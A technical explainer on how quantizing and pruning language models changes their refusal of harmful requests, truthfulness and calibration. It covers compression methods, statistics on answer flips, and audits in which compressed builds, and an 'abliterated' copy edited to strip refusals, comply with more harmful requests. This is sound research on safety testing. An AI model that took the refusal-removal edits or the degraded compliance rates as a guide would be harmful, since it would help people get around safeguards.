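# Effects of quantization and pruning on language model refusal, honesty and calibration

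## What compression does to a model, and what refusal, honesty and calibration are

Quantization and pruning make a trained language model smaller. Quantization stores each of the model's numbers with fewer bits, while pruning sets some of the numbers to zero or removes whole parts of the network. Companies and hobbyists use both to run models on cheaper hardware, so people often talk to a compressed copy even when the developer ran its safety tests on the original. Whether the test results still hold for the compressed copy is an open question, and it matters most for refusing harmful requests, giving truthful answers, and being confident only when right. Most of the evidence comes from open models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it is only a rough guide to the much larger systems behind the best-known chatbots.

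### Weights and rounding

A language model is mostly a long chain of matrix multiplications. The entries of the matrices are called weights, and training sets their values. The model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. Full precision means the format in which the developer trained or released the model, usually 16 bits (two bytes) per weight.

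Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) point out in *AWQ* that GPT-3, with 175 billion weights at two bytes each, needs 350 GB, while a B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre processors, has 192 GB of memory. Size also slows a model down, because it has to fetch its weights from memory again for each token it writes, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) compressed OPT-175B, an open model as large as GPT-3, to 3 bits per weight. It then took up about 63 GB, ran on one processor instead of five and produced tokens about 3.25 times as fast. For small models, the appeal of compression is more that they fit on a laptop or phone, work offline and keep the user's text on the device.

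Suppose the weights in some part of a model lie between −0.7 and 0.7, and quantization rounds each one to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced values. Four bits allow 16 values with 15 gaps between them, so each step is 1.4/15, or about 0.093. The rounding error, which is the difference between the new weight and the old one, is at most half a step, or about 0.047. Eight bits allow 256 values, which reduces the step to 1.4/255, or about 0.0055, and the largest error to about 0.0027. A weight of 0.29 becomes 0.327 at 4 bits and 0.288 at 8. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the general formula for the step as about 2*a*/(2^*b* − 1), where *b* is the number of bits and *a* is the largest absolute weight. If errors are spread evenly within a step, their variance is the step squared divided by 12, so removing one bit roughly quadruples the variance.

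The largest weight sets the step for all the others. If the group above included a single weight of 2.8, the 4-bit step would grow to 0.373, and every weight between 0 and 0.37 would turn into the same number. Practical formats therefore cut each matrix into small blocks and store a separate scale for each block, which adds a fraction of a bit per weight.

### Ways of quantizing

The example used round-to-nearest, which moves each weight to the closest allowed value and does nothing else. This works well at 8 bits but poorly at very low bit widths. Frantar and colleagues measured perplexity, a score for next-token prediction in which lower is better. For OPT-175B, round-to-nearest raised perplexity from 8.34 to 10.54 at 4 bits and to about 7,300 at 3 bits, where the model no longer worked.

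GPTQ rounds a layer's weights one column at a time, adjusting the remaining weights after each step to offset part of the rounding error. For example, if two weights of 0.29 always receive the same input, round-to-nearest raises both to 0.327, and their sum is off by 0.073. GPTQ raises the first to 0.327, lowers the second to 0.253 to compensate, and then rounds the second to 0.233, so the sum is off by 0.02. In general, it chooses quantized weights Ŵ that keep ‖WX − ŴX‖² small, where W holds the original weights and X holds the layer's inputs on some sample of text. With GPTQ, OPT-175B had a perplexity of 8.37 at 4 bits and 8.68 at 3 bits.

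That sample of text is the tuning sample. Papers call it calibration data, though calibration also has another meaning in this field. Frantar and colleagues used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from randomly crawled websites. Such text would include a dangerous request followed by a refusal only by chance, so nothing in the procedure specifically protects refusals.

AWQ is based on the observation that a few weights matter far more than the rest and can be identified from the activations. Lin and colleagues quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits by round-to-nearest, which raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping 1% of the weight channels in 16 bits lowered it to 11.39 when they chose the channels that meet large activations, but only to 22.37 when they chose the channels with large weights. Because mixed-precision storage is awkward for hardware, AWQ instead multiplies the important weights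 by a factor before rounding and divides the matching inputs by the same factor. This leaves the product unchanged and hardly changes the rounding step, so the error on those weights shrinks roughly by that factor. This method also gave a perplexity of 11.39. AWQ takes only average activation sizes from its tuning sample, and Lin and colleagues argue that this makes it less prone than GPTQ to overfit the sample.

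People who run models at home mostly encounter quantization through llama.cpp, a free program, and its file format, GGUF. The older quantization formats give each block of 32 weights one scale. The newer k-quants group 256 weights into a super-block, divide that into smaller groups and quantize the groups' scales too. Some variants also mix precisions. A file labelled Q4_K_M uses the "medium" variant of the 4-bit k-quant. Kurt notes that these formats grew out of discussion and code contributions on GitHub, with little formal evaluation.

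At 2 bits, a single weight can take only four values. Vector methods encode several weights together. *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) introduced AQLM, which represents each group of weights as a sum of vectors from learned lists, called codebooks. Eight weights coded with two codebooks of 256 vectors take 16 bits, or 2 per weight, plus a little for the codebooks themselves. That gives 65,536 possible groups, the same number as eight separate 2-bit weights. AQLM's advantage is that it places these possibilities where they best preserve the layer's output, instead of on a regular grid. QuIP#, a competing method, first rotates the weights to even out extreme values and then uses a fixed arrangement of points.

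FP8 and MXFP4 are number formats, and either round-to-nearest or GPTQ can choose the values stored in them. Floating-point formats use some bits for an exponent, so the allowed values are closer together near zero and further apart towards the extremes. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* proposed two 8-bit encodings in 2022, partly so that training and later use could share a format. E4M3 reaches ±448, while E5M2 has a wider range but less precision, as *FP8-LM* (2023) explains. With 4 bits, the only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. MXFP4 gives every 32 such numbers a shared scale, which must be a power of two, and averages 4.25 bits per weight. Nvidia's NVFP4 gives every 16 numbers a finer scale and averages 4.5 bits. It also adds one scale for the whole matrix, which can be done in software for other block formats too, according to *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026). *Bridging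 the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) describes FP8 as nearly lossless but reports relative accuracy losses of around 10% with MXFP4, in tests that mostly quantized activations as well as weights. Because "four-bit" can refer to different formats and methods, it is more useful to compare builds, where a build is one compressed copy made by one method with one set of settings.

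The methods described so far compress a model after training, but developers can also quantize during training, so that the model learns with the rounding in place. Lin and colleagues thought this took too much computation for large models, but OpenAI did a version of it for its open gpt-oss models. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI put more than 90% of the weights into MXFP4, a 4-bit format, for post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The larger model fits on a single 80 GB processor. Its 4-bit version is the original release, so it counts as full precision in the sense used here.

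Some systems also quantize activations. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, and W8A8 means 8 bits for both. Activations are harder to round because a few can be up to a hundred times larger than average, and these widen the rounding step as the weight of 2.8 did. A server may also compress the attention cache, which stores "key" and "value" vectors for every earlier token so the model doesn't have to recompute them. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes storing them at 8, 4 or 2 bits instead of 16. *KIVI* (2024), a 2-bit method, treats keys and values differently because only keys show a pattern of outlier channels. The server's operator chooses these settings, so a model loaded from the same weight file can behave differently on different servers.

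### Ways of pruning

The oldest approach, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero, regardless of how large their inputs are. Suppose a neuron computes 0.1·x₁ + 0.5·x₂, where x₁ is typically 20 and x₂ is typically 1. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1, which typically contributes 2 to the output, and keeps the 0.5, which typically contributes 0.5. This flaw is serious in large language models, where some activations are that much larger than others. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) found that magnitude pruning preserved OPT-175B's accuracy only up to about 10% of weights removed, and that accuracy collapsed beyond 30%.

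Wanda corrects this with a tuning sample. It scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights in each neuron. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones, much as GPTQ does for rounding. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced Wanda in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. They removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B and averaged its accuracy over seven tasks. The intact model scored 60.0%, compared with 46.9% after magnitude pruning, 54.2% after Wanda and 54.9% after SparseGPT. At 65 billion parameters, Wanda lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so a result from a 7-billion-parameter model may overstate the harm to a larger one. Zeros in arbitrary places do little to speed up a model on ordinary hardware. Nvidia's chips can exploit a fixed pattern of two zeros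 in every four weights, but with that pattern Wanda's score on the 7B model fell to 48.5%.

A cruder option is to remove whole layers. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) describes a method that finds the block of consecutive layers across which the activations change direction least, removes it, and then trains the model a little more to repair the damage. This training also changes the weights, so a test of the resulting model measures the combined effect of removing layers and retraining.

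### Refusal, truthfulness, honesty, calibration

A model refuses when it declines a request, as it should when asked how to build a pipe bomb. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a stuck process. Refusal and over-refusal need to be measured together, because a model that declines everything has a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests but is useless. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. It cannot be calculated by subtracting the refusal rate from 100%, because a damaged model may answer a harmful request with rambling that neither declines nor helps.

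A model is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if it says what it internally represents as true. Suppose a user asks whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a common belief that studies have not borne out. A model that answers yes is untruthful. It is still honest if it has absorbed the popular belief, but dishonest if its internal state encodes "no" and it says yes because the user plainly expects that. Compression could damage either property without the other. For instance, a compressed model might lose some facts but still faithfully report what it represents as true. Most tests cannot separate the two properties. TruthfulQA, the most common one in this field, has 817 questions built around popular misconceptions and scores only whether the answer is true. *LLMCBench* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) defines truthfulness similarly, as giving correct facts despite noise,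 misinformation or bias in the input.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days given a 70% chance of rain. A language model's confidence may be the probability it assigns to its chosen answer, or a figure it writes out ("I'm 90% sure"). Calibration is usually summarized as calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A compressed model may give the same answers as the original but attach the wrong confidence to them, so accuracy alone cannot show whether compression has harmed calibration.

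### Labelling replies

Measuring refusal requires deciding whether each free-text reply is a refusal. The simplest method is to search for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This gives the same result every time, but it wrongly counts replies such as "I'm sorry you're locked out; here is how to pick the lock" as refusals.

Judges, which are language models instructed to label replies, handle that case, as do smaller classifiers trained for the purpose. Both have more trouble with broken text. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) scored the output of pruned Llama-2 models with automatic classifiers and saw toxicity fall almost to zero under heavy magnitude pruning, because the models had stopped producing English and the classifiers scored the broken text as harmless.

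Human raters notice gibberish and repetition, but they disagree about borderline cases. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, had five linguists label answers to 1,067 risky questions as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or error (gibberish or repetition). Although the linguists had experience with this exact task, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.623 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

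The same experiment is one of the few to test a judge on compressed models. The judge, Gemma 2 27B, agreed with the humans 92% of the time, but it understated the effect of compression on Llama-3.1-8B. Between full precision and a 2-bit build, the share of answers rated safe fell 11.8 points by the humans' labels (90.6% to 78.8%) and 8.8 points by the judge's (93.1% to 84.3%), about a quarter less. The humans put 6.3% of the 2-bit build's replies in the error category, against 0.7% at full precision, and the judge probably labelled some of those as safe. A before-and-after comparison needs a judge that errs equally often on both builds. High overall agreement doesn't guarantee this, because compression can change the text in ways that change the judge's error rate. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) also compared its labellers with human annotation, on 200 items, and found 97% agreement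 for GPT-4o and 91% for a smaller classifier.

### Why perplexity became the usual check

Perplexity can be computed on any text without labels. It is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to each token that actually came next, flipping the sign and exponentiating. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The logarithm of perplexity is the same quantity that training minimizes. Frantar and colleagues chose perplexity for GPTQ because it is particularly sensitive to quantization, which is a sound reason when comparing two ways of rounding the same matrix. Researchers also adopted benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, because a program can mark them.

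Comparisons across papers are shakier. Yang and colleagues found one paper that gave LLaMA-7B, uncompressed, a perplexity of 12.62 and another that gave it 5.68. Within a single set-up the numbers behave much better. Kurt ran llama.cpp's formats on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with these results among others (GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems):

| Format | Size (GiB) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
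| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit original | 15.0 | 7.32 | 63.5 | 77.6 |
| Q8_0 | 7.9 | 7.33 | 63.4 | 77.5 |
| Q5_0 | 5.2 | 7.43 | 63.2 | 79.1 |
| Q5_K_S | 5.2 | 7.43 | 63.4 | 75.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.6 | 7.56 | 62.4 | 77.4 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.4 | 8.96 | 59.3 | 68.3 |

Perplexity distinguishes the 3-bit build from the rest, which helps in choosing a file to download. But the two 5-bit builds have the same size and perplexity and score 3.4 points apart on mathematics. Some of that gap may be chance, and Kurt warns against reading much into small differences, but equal perplexity still does not guarantee equal behaviour, even on ordinary schoolwork.

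Perplexity is an even less direct test of refusal. It is usually measured on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. WikiText contains no user requests, so a compressed model could in principle lose many of its refusals and still score the same. Frantar and colleagues raised the general concern in 2022, when they called for a thorough study of how compression affects "secondary measures", especially bias. Four years later, von Rad and colleagues found that the field still relied heavily on WikiText perplexity and tests of factual knowledge. They compared seven compression methods and concluded that retained performance does not indicate preserved safety.

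## Why single answers change while average scores hold

A test score is an average over many answers. Compression slightly changes the probabilities the model assigns to the options for every question, but its answer usually changes only where two options had similar probabilities. Some of these changes turn wrong answers into right ones and others do the reverse, so a compressed model can keep its score and still answer many questions differently.

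### The margin

Suppose a model is given a harmful request and can begin its reply only with "I can't" or "Sure". Its margin is the log-probability of the more likely opening minus that of the other. If the margin is 0.3 in favor of refusing, "I can't" is e^0.3, or 1.35, times as likely as "Sure", so the probabilities are 57% and 43%. With a margin of 2.0, they are 88% and 12%.

Rounding the weights moves the margin by an amount that calculus can estimate. Each weight has a gradient, the rate at which the margin changes as that weight changes. Multiplying each weight's gradient *g* by its rounding error *e* and adding up the products gives

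new margin ≈ old margin + Σ *g*·*e*

This first-order estimate treats the margin as a linear function of the weights, which is accurate only for small errors. The choice flips if the sum goes against the preferred option and is larger than the old margin. Suppose the sum is 0.5 against refusal. If the model refused a request with a margin of 0.3, the margin becomes −0.2 and the model complies. If it refused with a margin of 2.0, the margin becomes 1.5 and the model still refuses, though the probability of refusal drops from 88% to 82%. The gradients depend on the request, so the same rounding errors can make the model more likely to comply with some requests and to refuse others.

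If the rounding errors are unrelated to the gradients, the products partly cancel, and their sum behaves like a draw from a bell curve centred on zero. Its standard deviation σ is the rounding step times the length of the gradient vector, divided by √12. The chance of a flip is then Φ(−margin/σ), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. When σ is 0.5, an answer with a margin of 0.3 has a 27% chance of flipping, and one with a margin of 2.0 has about a 0.003% chance. Going from 4 bits to 8 makes the rounding step 17 times smaller, which reduces σ to 0.03 and makes a flip very unlikely even at a margin of 0.3.

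In *A First-Order Theory of Decision Flips Under Post-Training Quantization*, Razan and Shivam (2026) tested a noise model of this kind on refusal by comparing how random weight noise and real 4-bit rounding affected the margin at the first token of the reply. Kaya (2026) reports in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the noise model predicted too few flips, but that the refusals that flipped were the ones that had been weakest in the full-precision model.

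The bell-curve formula has had similar results elsewhere. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) applied it to six reward models, which score replies for use in training assistants. In NF4, a 4-bit format, the observed flip rates were close to the formula's predictions. Across 30 combinations of model and quantizer, at least 88.9% of the flips had an original margin below 2σ. The formula failed for some judges. A 4-bit round-to-nearest build of Qwen2.5-3B changed 37.6% of its decisions as a judge, while the formula predicted 23.6%, because judges also flipped at margins of 3σ to 5σ. Refusals come from general chat models like Qwen2.5-3B, so the formula probably predicts which refusals will flip more reliably than how many will.

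Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) proposed a different pattern in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. In sixteen models, as Kaya summarizes their result, quantization shrank the margins instead of adding random noise, and it affected some kinds of decision more than others. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes the shrinkage as roughly linear, which means a rule of the form

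new margin ≈ *c* × old margin + *b*

Multiplying a margin by 0.8 shrinks it but cannot change its sign, so flips must come from the constant *b* or from scatter around the line. With *c* at 0.8 and *b* at −0.3, a margin of 0.3 becomes −0.06 and flips, while a margin of 2.0 becomes 1.3 and does not. Random scatter causes flips in both directions, which tend to cancel in the average score. A constant pushes every decision of the same kind in the same direction, so its effect would appear in the average. It is still unclear whether refusal flips in chat models come from scatter or a constant shift.

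### Which answers flip

With decision models, which choose among given options, researchers can directly compare confidence with flips. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) did this for Clef-flash. The original model gave its top option a probability below 0.7 on 16.3% of the questions, and those questions accounted for 90% of the flips in the Q4_K_M build and 86% in the NVFP4 build. The NVFP4 build changed only 11 of the 18,125 answers in which the original had at least 90% confidence.

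Quantization can flip about half of a model's near-tied choices. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examined LLaDA and Dream, two models that fill in many words of a reply at once instead of writing from left to right. With weights and activations at 4 bits, 47% of LLaDA's near-ties (choices with a margin below 0.1) flipped, as did 51% of Dream's.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) ran the largest test on socially sensitive questions in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They made five quantized builds of each of ten chat models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and ran them on 13 sets of questions about social bias. They measured uncertainty by entropy, scaled from 0 when a model puts all its probability on one option to 1 when it spreads it evenly. Quantization changed 10–20% of answers with entropy above 0.66 and, on most sets, less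 than 2% of those with entropy below 0.33. Fewer than 1% of answers changed on SocialStigmaQA, where the models were almost certain that they should choose "can't tell". That set is probably the closest of the 13 to a test of firm refusals.

Questions that a model is uncertain about could differ from the rest in other ways, such as difficulty or length. To test whether uncertainty itself makes answers flip, Hua and colleagues trained models to be less certain before quantizing them. More answers then flipped, which supports that explanation. Four to six times as many answers changed at 4 bits as at 8.

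Two requests with equal margins can carry different risks, because σ varies between inputs. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues compared 3- and 4-bit quantization methods on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Across 50 pairs of methods, the errors on passages of web text had an average correlation of 0.82. A passage with large errors under one method is therefore likely to have large errors under another, and the size of the full-precision model's activations helps predict which passages these will be. A developer could in principle use the full-precision model to list the requests most at risk before compressing it.

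### Flips and churn

A flip is a change in one test item's label between two builds. Churn is the share of items that flip in either direction, and the net shift is the change in the overall rate after opposite flips cancel. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues introduced flips as a measure of compression in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024). They tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks, using Llama 2 and Yi chat models of up to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy changed by 2 points or less, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only 8-bit GPTQ left nearly all answers unchanged. These counts include only changes between right and wrong answers. Also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise them by 43% on MMLU.

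Pruning followed the same pattern. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of Llama-2-13B's weights with Wanda, the model's MMLU accuracy barely changed, but the share of its answers that flipped rose steadily.

Many changes to single answers cancel out in the average score because models are less sure of their wrong answers, so those change more often. On MMLU, Llama-2-70B's top option led the second by 0.758 in probability when it was right and by 0.434 when it was wrong. A 4-bit version changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. If both changed at the same rate, accuracy would usually fall, because there are usually more right answers than wrong ones. Every right answer that changes also becomes wrong, while a wrong answer on a four-option exam can change to three other options, only one of which is right.

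Suppose the original model answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. At those rates, the 4-bit build changes 30 right answers and about 53 wrong ones. If half of the 53 land on the right option, rather than the one in three expected by chance, the build loses 30 correct answers and gains about 26. Its score falls by only 0.4 points, although 5.6% of the answers have flipped between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that changed answers landed on the right option more often than chance would predict, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

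Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, since a token that becomes less likely can offset one that becomes more likely. Dutta and colleagues plotted the token-by-token changes for four quantization schemes, and the changes looked like symmetric noise. They recommend using KL divergence alongside perplexity. For each token, KL divergence sums *P* × log(*P*/*Q*) over the possible next tokens, where *P* is the original model's probability and *Q* is the compressed model's. This sum is never negative, so changes at different tokens cannot cancel. On MMLU, the rank correlation between KL divergence and the share of flips was 0.98.

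*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) measured churn in public test records for 1,707 pairings of a compressed model with a benchmark task. The models range from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters, and the largest are far bigger than the small models used for most safety results. Median churn was 12.0%, while the median net change in accuracy was 2.2 points. In 145 pairings the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of these it got different items right. In the most extreme case, a 198-question section of MMLU, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

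Exact ties are more likely to occur by chance on small test sets, and the records are not a random sample because they include only models that people chose to submit or publish. But the ratio of churn to net change was similar in two very different groups. Median churn was 13.7% in builds that hobbyists made from 2023-era models and 4.8% in newer builds from one vendor. Churn was about 5.2 times the net change in both groups, so better methods reduced churn but did not make the score a more complete measure of it.

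### Does churn matter if the average holds?

Changes in single answers may not matter for many purposes. If people ask a model the kinds of questions in the benchmark, and only the share of right answers counts, the net change in that share is the relevant number. A changed answer can also exaggerate how much the model has changed. Most tests always take the model's most likely option, whereas chat services often sample from the probabilities. With sampling, the original model would begin to comply with the request with a margin of 0.3 43% of the time, and the compressed model 55% of the time. The test label changes from refusal to compliance, but the probability of a compliant start rises by only 12 percentage points.

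Changed answers, or flips, matter even when average scores hold, partly because people use chat models for writing. The model chooses each word in turn, and an early change can alter everything after it. If each word independently had a 1% chance of changing, about 63% of hundred-word replies would contain at least one change. Dutta and colleagues found that 12–30% of answers flipped at 8 and 4 bits on GSM8K, where the model writes out several steps of reasoning, compared with 2–4% on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. They also had GPT-4 grade replies to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and it gave lower grades to the versions with more flips.

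The other reason is that flips may be spread unevenly across groups or topics. Hua and colleagues found that up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased with no significant change in the overall bias score. That figure comes from a set of open-ended conversations labelled by an automatic classifier, but 13–14% of answers also switched in two multiple-choice sets. Bias worsened by as much as 18.6% for some social groups and eased by as much as 14.1% for others. A refusal rate could similarly stay the same if, for example, a model helped more with weapons but refused more medical questions.

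Cancellation also requires that the original model refuse many requests and comply with many others. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gives an example from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, although it quantized the attention cache and not the weights. Mistral-7B refused 63.1% of the requests originally and 63.5% with a 3-bit cache. Yet 17.1% of its original refusals, about 56, flipped to compliance. About 58 other answers must therefore have flipped to refusal, so roughly 22% of all answers changed. DeepSeek-7B originally refused 93.8% of the requests, which left only 32 that could flip to refusal. With a 3-bit cache, 51.6% of its refusals flipped to compliance and its refusal rate fell to 47.7%.

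Even noise that favors neither refusing nor answering can lower a well-behaved model's refusal rate. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, the model narrowly refuses 60 and narrowly answers 10. If noise turns all 70 decisions into coin tosses, the model loses about 30 refusals and gains about 5, so its refusal rate falls by about 2.5 percentage points. *QuantiBias* (2026) makes this argument for models that decline to endorse biased statements. It predicts that if most of the margins are on the declining side, harm will not decrease as compression gets stronger. A systematic shift in the margins, like the constant *b* above, could be larger than this effect and go in either direction.

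### A new tuning sample can change the winner

Published comparisons often rank compression methods on differences of a point or less. Singh tested how stable such rankings are. For each of four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, Singh made five 4-bit builds with GPTQ and five with AWQ. Each round used a new tuning sample of 128 passages from the same collection of web text, and both methods used the same sample. Singh compared the builds on MMLU and GSM8K.

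In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing only the sample reversed which method scored higher. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 74.3% with GPTQ and 73.7% with AWQ, but GPTQ's score varied by up to 4.8 points across samples. On 17.7% of the items, one method gave a right answer and the other a wrong one, a share about 30 times the gap between their averages. The median ratio of disagreement to gap across the eight combinations was 12.7. Two compressed copies tend to be closer to each other in accuracy than either is to the original, so the items only one copy gets right are more nearly balanced by the items only the other gets right.

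The evidence is stronger on MMLU, with over 14,000 questions, than on GSM8K, where Singh used 1,000 and most gaps between methods were too small to measure well. Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K. Averaging over the five samples gave a fairly stable ranking in six of the eight combinations, so the methods may differ consistently in ways that testing a single build would miss. But most people download a single build, so "4-bit GPTQ" is an incomplete description for them, and the results of a refusal test on one such build may not apply to another made with different text.

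### Finding no difference does not show equivalence

Suppose a tester sends 50 harmful requests to a model and to its compressed copy. Five answers change from refusal to compliance and three change the other way, so the refusal rate drops by 4 percentage points. McNemar's test, the usual one for paired yes-or-no data, uses only the eight answers that changed. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 5 to 3 would occur 73% of the time, so the tester has found no evidence of a difference in refusal rate.

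That does not make the two models equivalent. The 90% confidence interval for the drop in refusals runs from about −5 to +13 points, so the copy might well fulfil 13 more of every 100 harmful requests. A test with 20 requests instead of 50 would have been even less likely to detect a difference, so counting "no significant difference" as success would make the smallest test the easiest to pass.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that any change is acceptably small. The tester names a tolerance, the largest acceptable change, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out anything larger in both directions. The standard procedure, two one-sided tests, amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the tolerance. Kaya did this for Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits with a tolerance of 5 points. With a judge's labels on 562 requests, the interval for the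 change in harmful replies was −3.0 to +3.0, which passes. With human labels on far fewer replies, the interval was −9.1 to +10.7, which does not pass, even though the central estimate was only +0.7.

The required number of prompts follows from the churn. Score each request +1 if it flips to compliance, −1 if it flips to refusal and 0 if it stays the same. If the flips balance, the average score is zero and its variance is the churn, so the standard error of the net shift is √(churn/*n*) for *n* requests. Singh's formula sets the tolerance equal to 1.645 + 0.842 of these standard errors:

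*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × churn / tolerance²

The 1.645 limits false claims of equivalence to 5%, and the 0.842 is meant to give truly equivalent models an 80% chance of passing. Kaya provides realistic values for churn. When the first eight tokens of a compliant reply were already in place, 4-bit builds changed the label on about 18% of requests in two small chat models and on 8% in a third. With churn of 18% and a tolerance of 5 points, the formula gives 446 prompts. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of prompts, so a tolerance of 2 points requires 2,783.

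Those figures are too low for an 80% chance of passing. The formula assumes that the true difference is zero, and in that case each of the two one-sided tests has a 20% chance of failing. The models pass only if both succeed, which happens 60% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 restores the 80%:

| Churn | Tolerance (points) | Prompts by Singh's formula | Prompts for an 80% chance of passing |
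| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8% | 5 | 198 | 275 |
| 8% | 2 | 1,237 | 1,713 |
| 18% | 5 | 446 | 617 |
| 18% | 2 | 2,783 | 3,854 |

If the true difference is not zero, the test needs even more prompts, because the data must distinguish that difference from the tolerance. With churn of 18%, a true loss of 2 points and a tolerance of 5 points, the gap is only 3 points, and the test needs about 1,240 prompts. AdvBench's 520 requests are too few for this case or for the 617 prompts in the table.

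Sending the same prompts to both models reduces the number of prompts needed. With separate prompts for each model, the variance would be 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the refusal rate. For a model that refuses 60% of requests, the variance would be 0.48 instead of 0.18, so the test would need 2.7 times as many prompts. A benchmark's difficulty doesn't reliably predict how many items are needed. At a tolerance of 2 points, Singh's formula gives 2,164 items for MMLU but only 749 for GPQA, a harder science exam, because compression had changed fewer of the GPQA results.

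The scoring method also has to stay fixed. Singh found that using a different rule to extract the final answer from the text raised the same model's GSM8K score from 23.2% to 56.6%.

Few public comparisons are large enough to establish either equivalence or a difference. Among the newer builds in Singh's records, 17% passed an equivalence test at 2 points, 6% showed a detectable difference, and the remaining 78% did neither. None of the 16 published claims of equivalence that Singh audited had named a tolerance in advance. Safety testers need more prompts if they want to know that no single kind of request has become more dangerous, because the numbers in the table then apply to each category separately. Ten categories at 18% churn and a tolerance of 5 points would take about 6,000 prompts.

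## Refusal before and after quantization

The most direct test of whether quantization weakens refusal is to send the same harmful requests to a model and its quantized builds. At least five audits since 2024 have done this, mostly on small open models. Their conclusions range from almost no harm to the loss of most refusals.

One of the earliest audits, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024), ran compressed Llama 2 models through a broad set of trustworthiness tests. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reports that this audit found quantization generally safer than pruning, and that models quantized to 4 bits or more kept or improved the original's fairness. Later audits covered newer models and more methods, and their results were less consistent.

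### Human labels for Llama and Mistral

The best labels come from Kharinaev and colleagues, who had five linguists read the replies that four versions of Llama-3.1-8B gave to 1,067 questions from XSafety, an older collection. To select the questions, the researchers had GPT-4o estimate how likely a model would be to decline each one, kept those that scored above 50 out of 100, and then removed poor questions by hand.

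The linguists judged 7.4% of the original model's replies unsafe. For a 4-bit build made with QUIK, which leaves the most important weights unrounded, the figure was 7.8%, a difference of about four replies. For a 2-bit QuIP# build it was 13.5%, still far below the 37.0% for the fourth version, an "abliterated" copy whose weights had been deliberately edited to remove refusals.

Kharinaev and colleagues also used a judge to compare more methods on two models. The table gives the share of replies that the judge rated safe.

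| Build | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QuIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QuIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method on Llama but the least safe on Mistral. Chance probably doesn't explain the 8.4-point fall on Mistral, because even if a quarter of the labels had flipped, the standard error of the net shift would be only about 1.5 points. But the Mistral build was also much worse at answering factual questions from supplied documents, so it may have been a poor build. The number of bits did not reliably predict safety either. On Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was about as safe as AWQ at 4 bits.

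The size of the effect depended on the choice of questions. AWQ lowered Llama's safety score by only 0.6 points on the full XSafety collection, compared with 3.6 points on the harder selection. This difference would be expected if quantization mostly affects close decisions, because an easy collection contains few of them.

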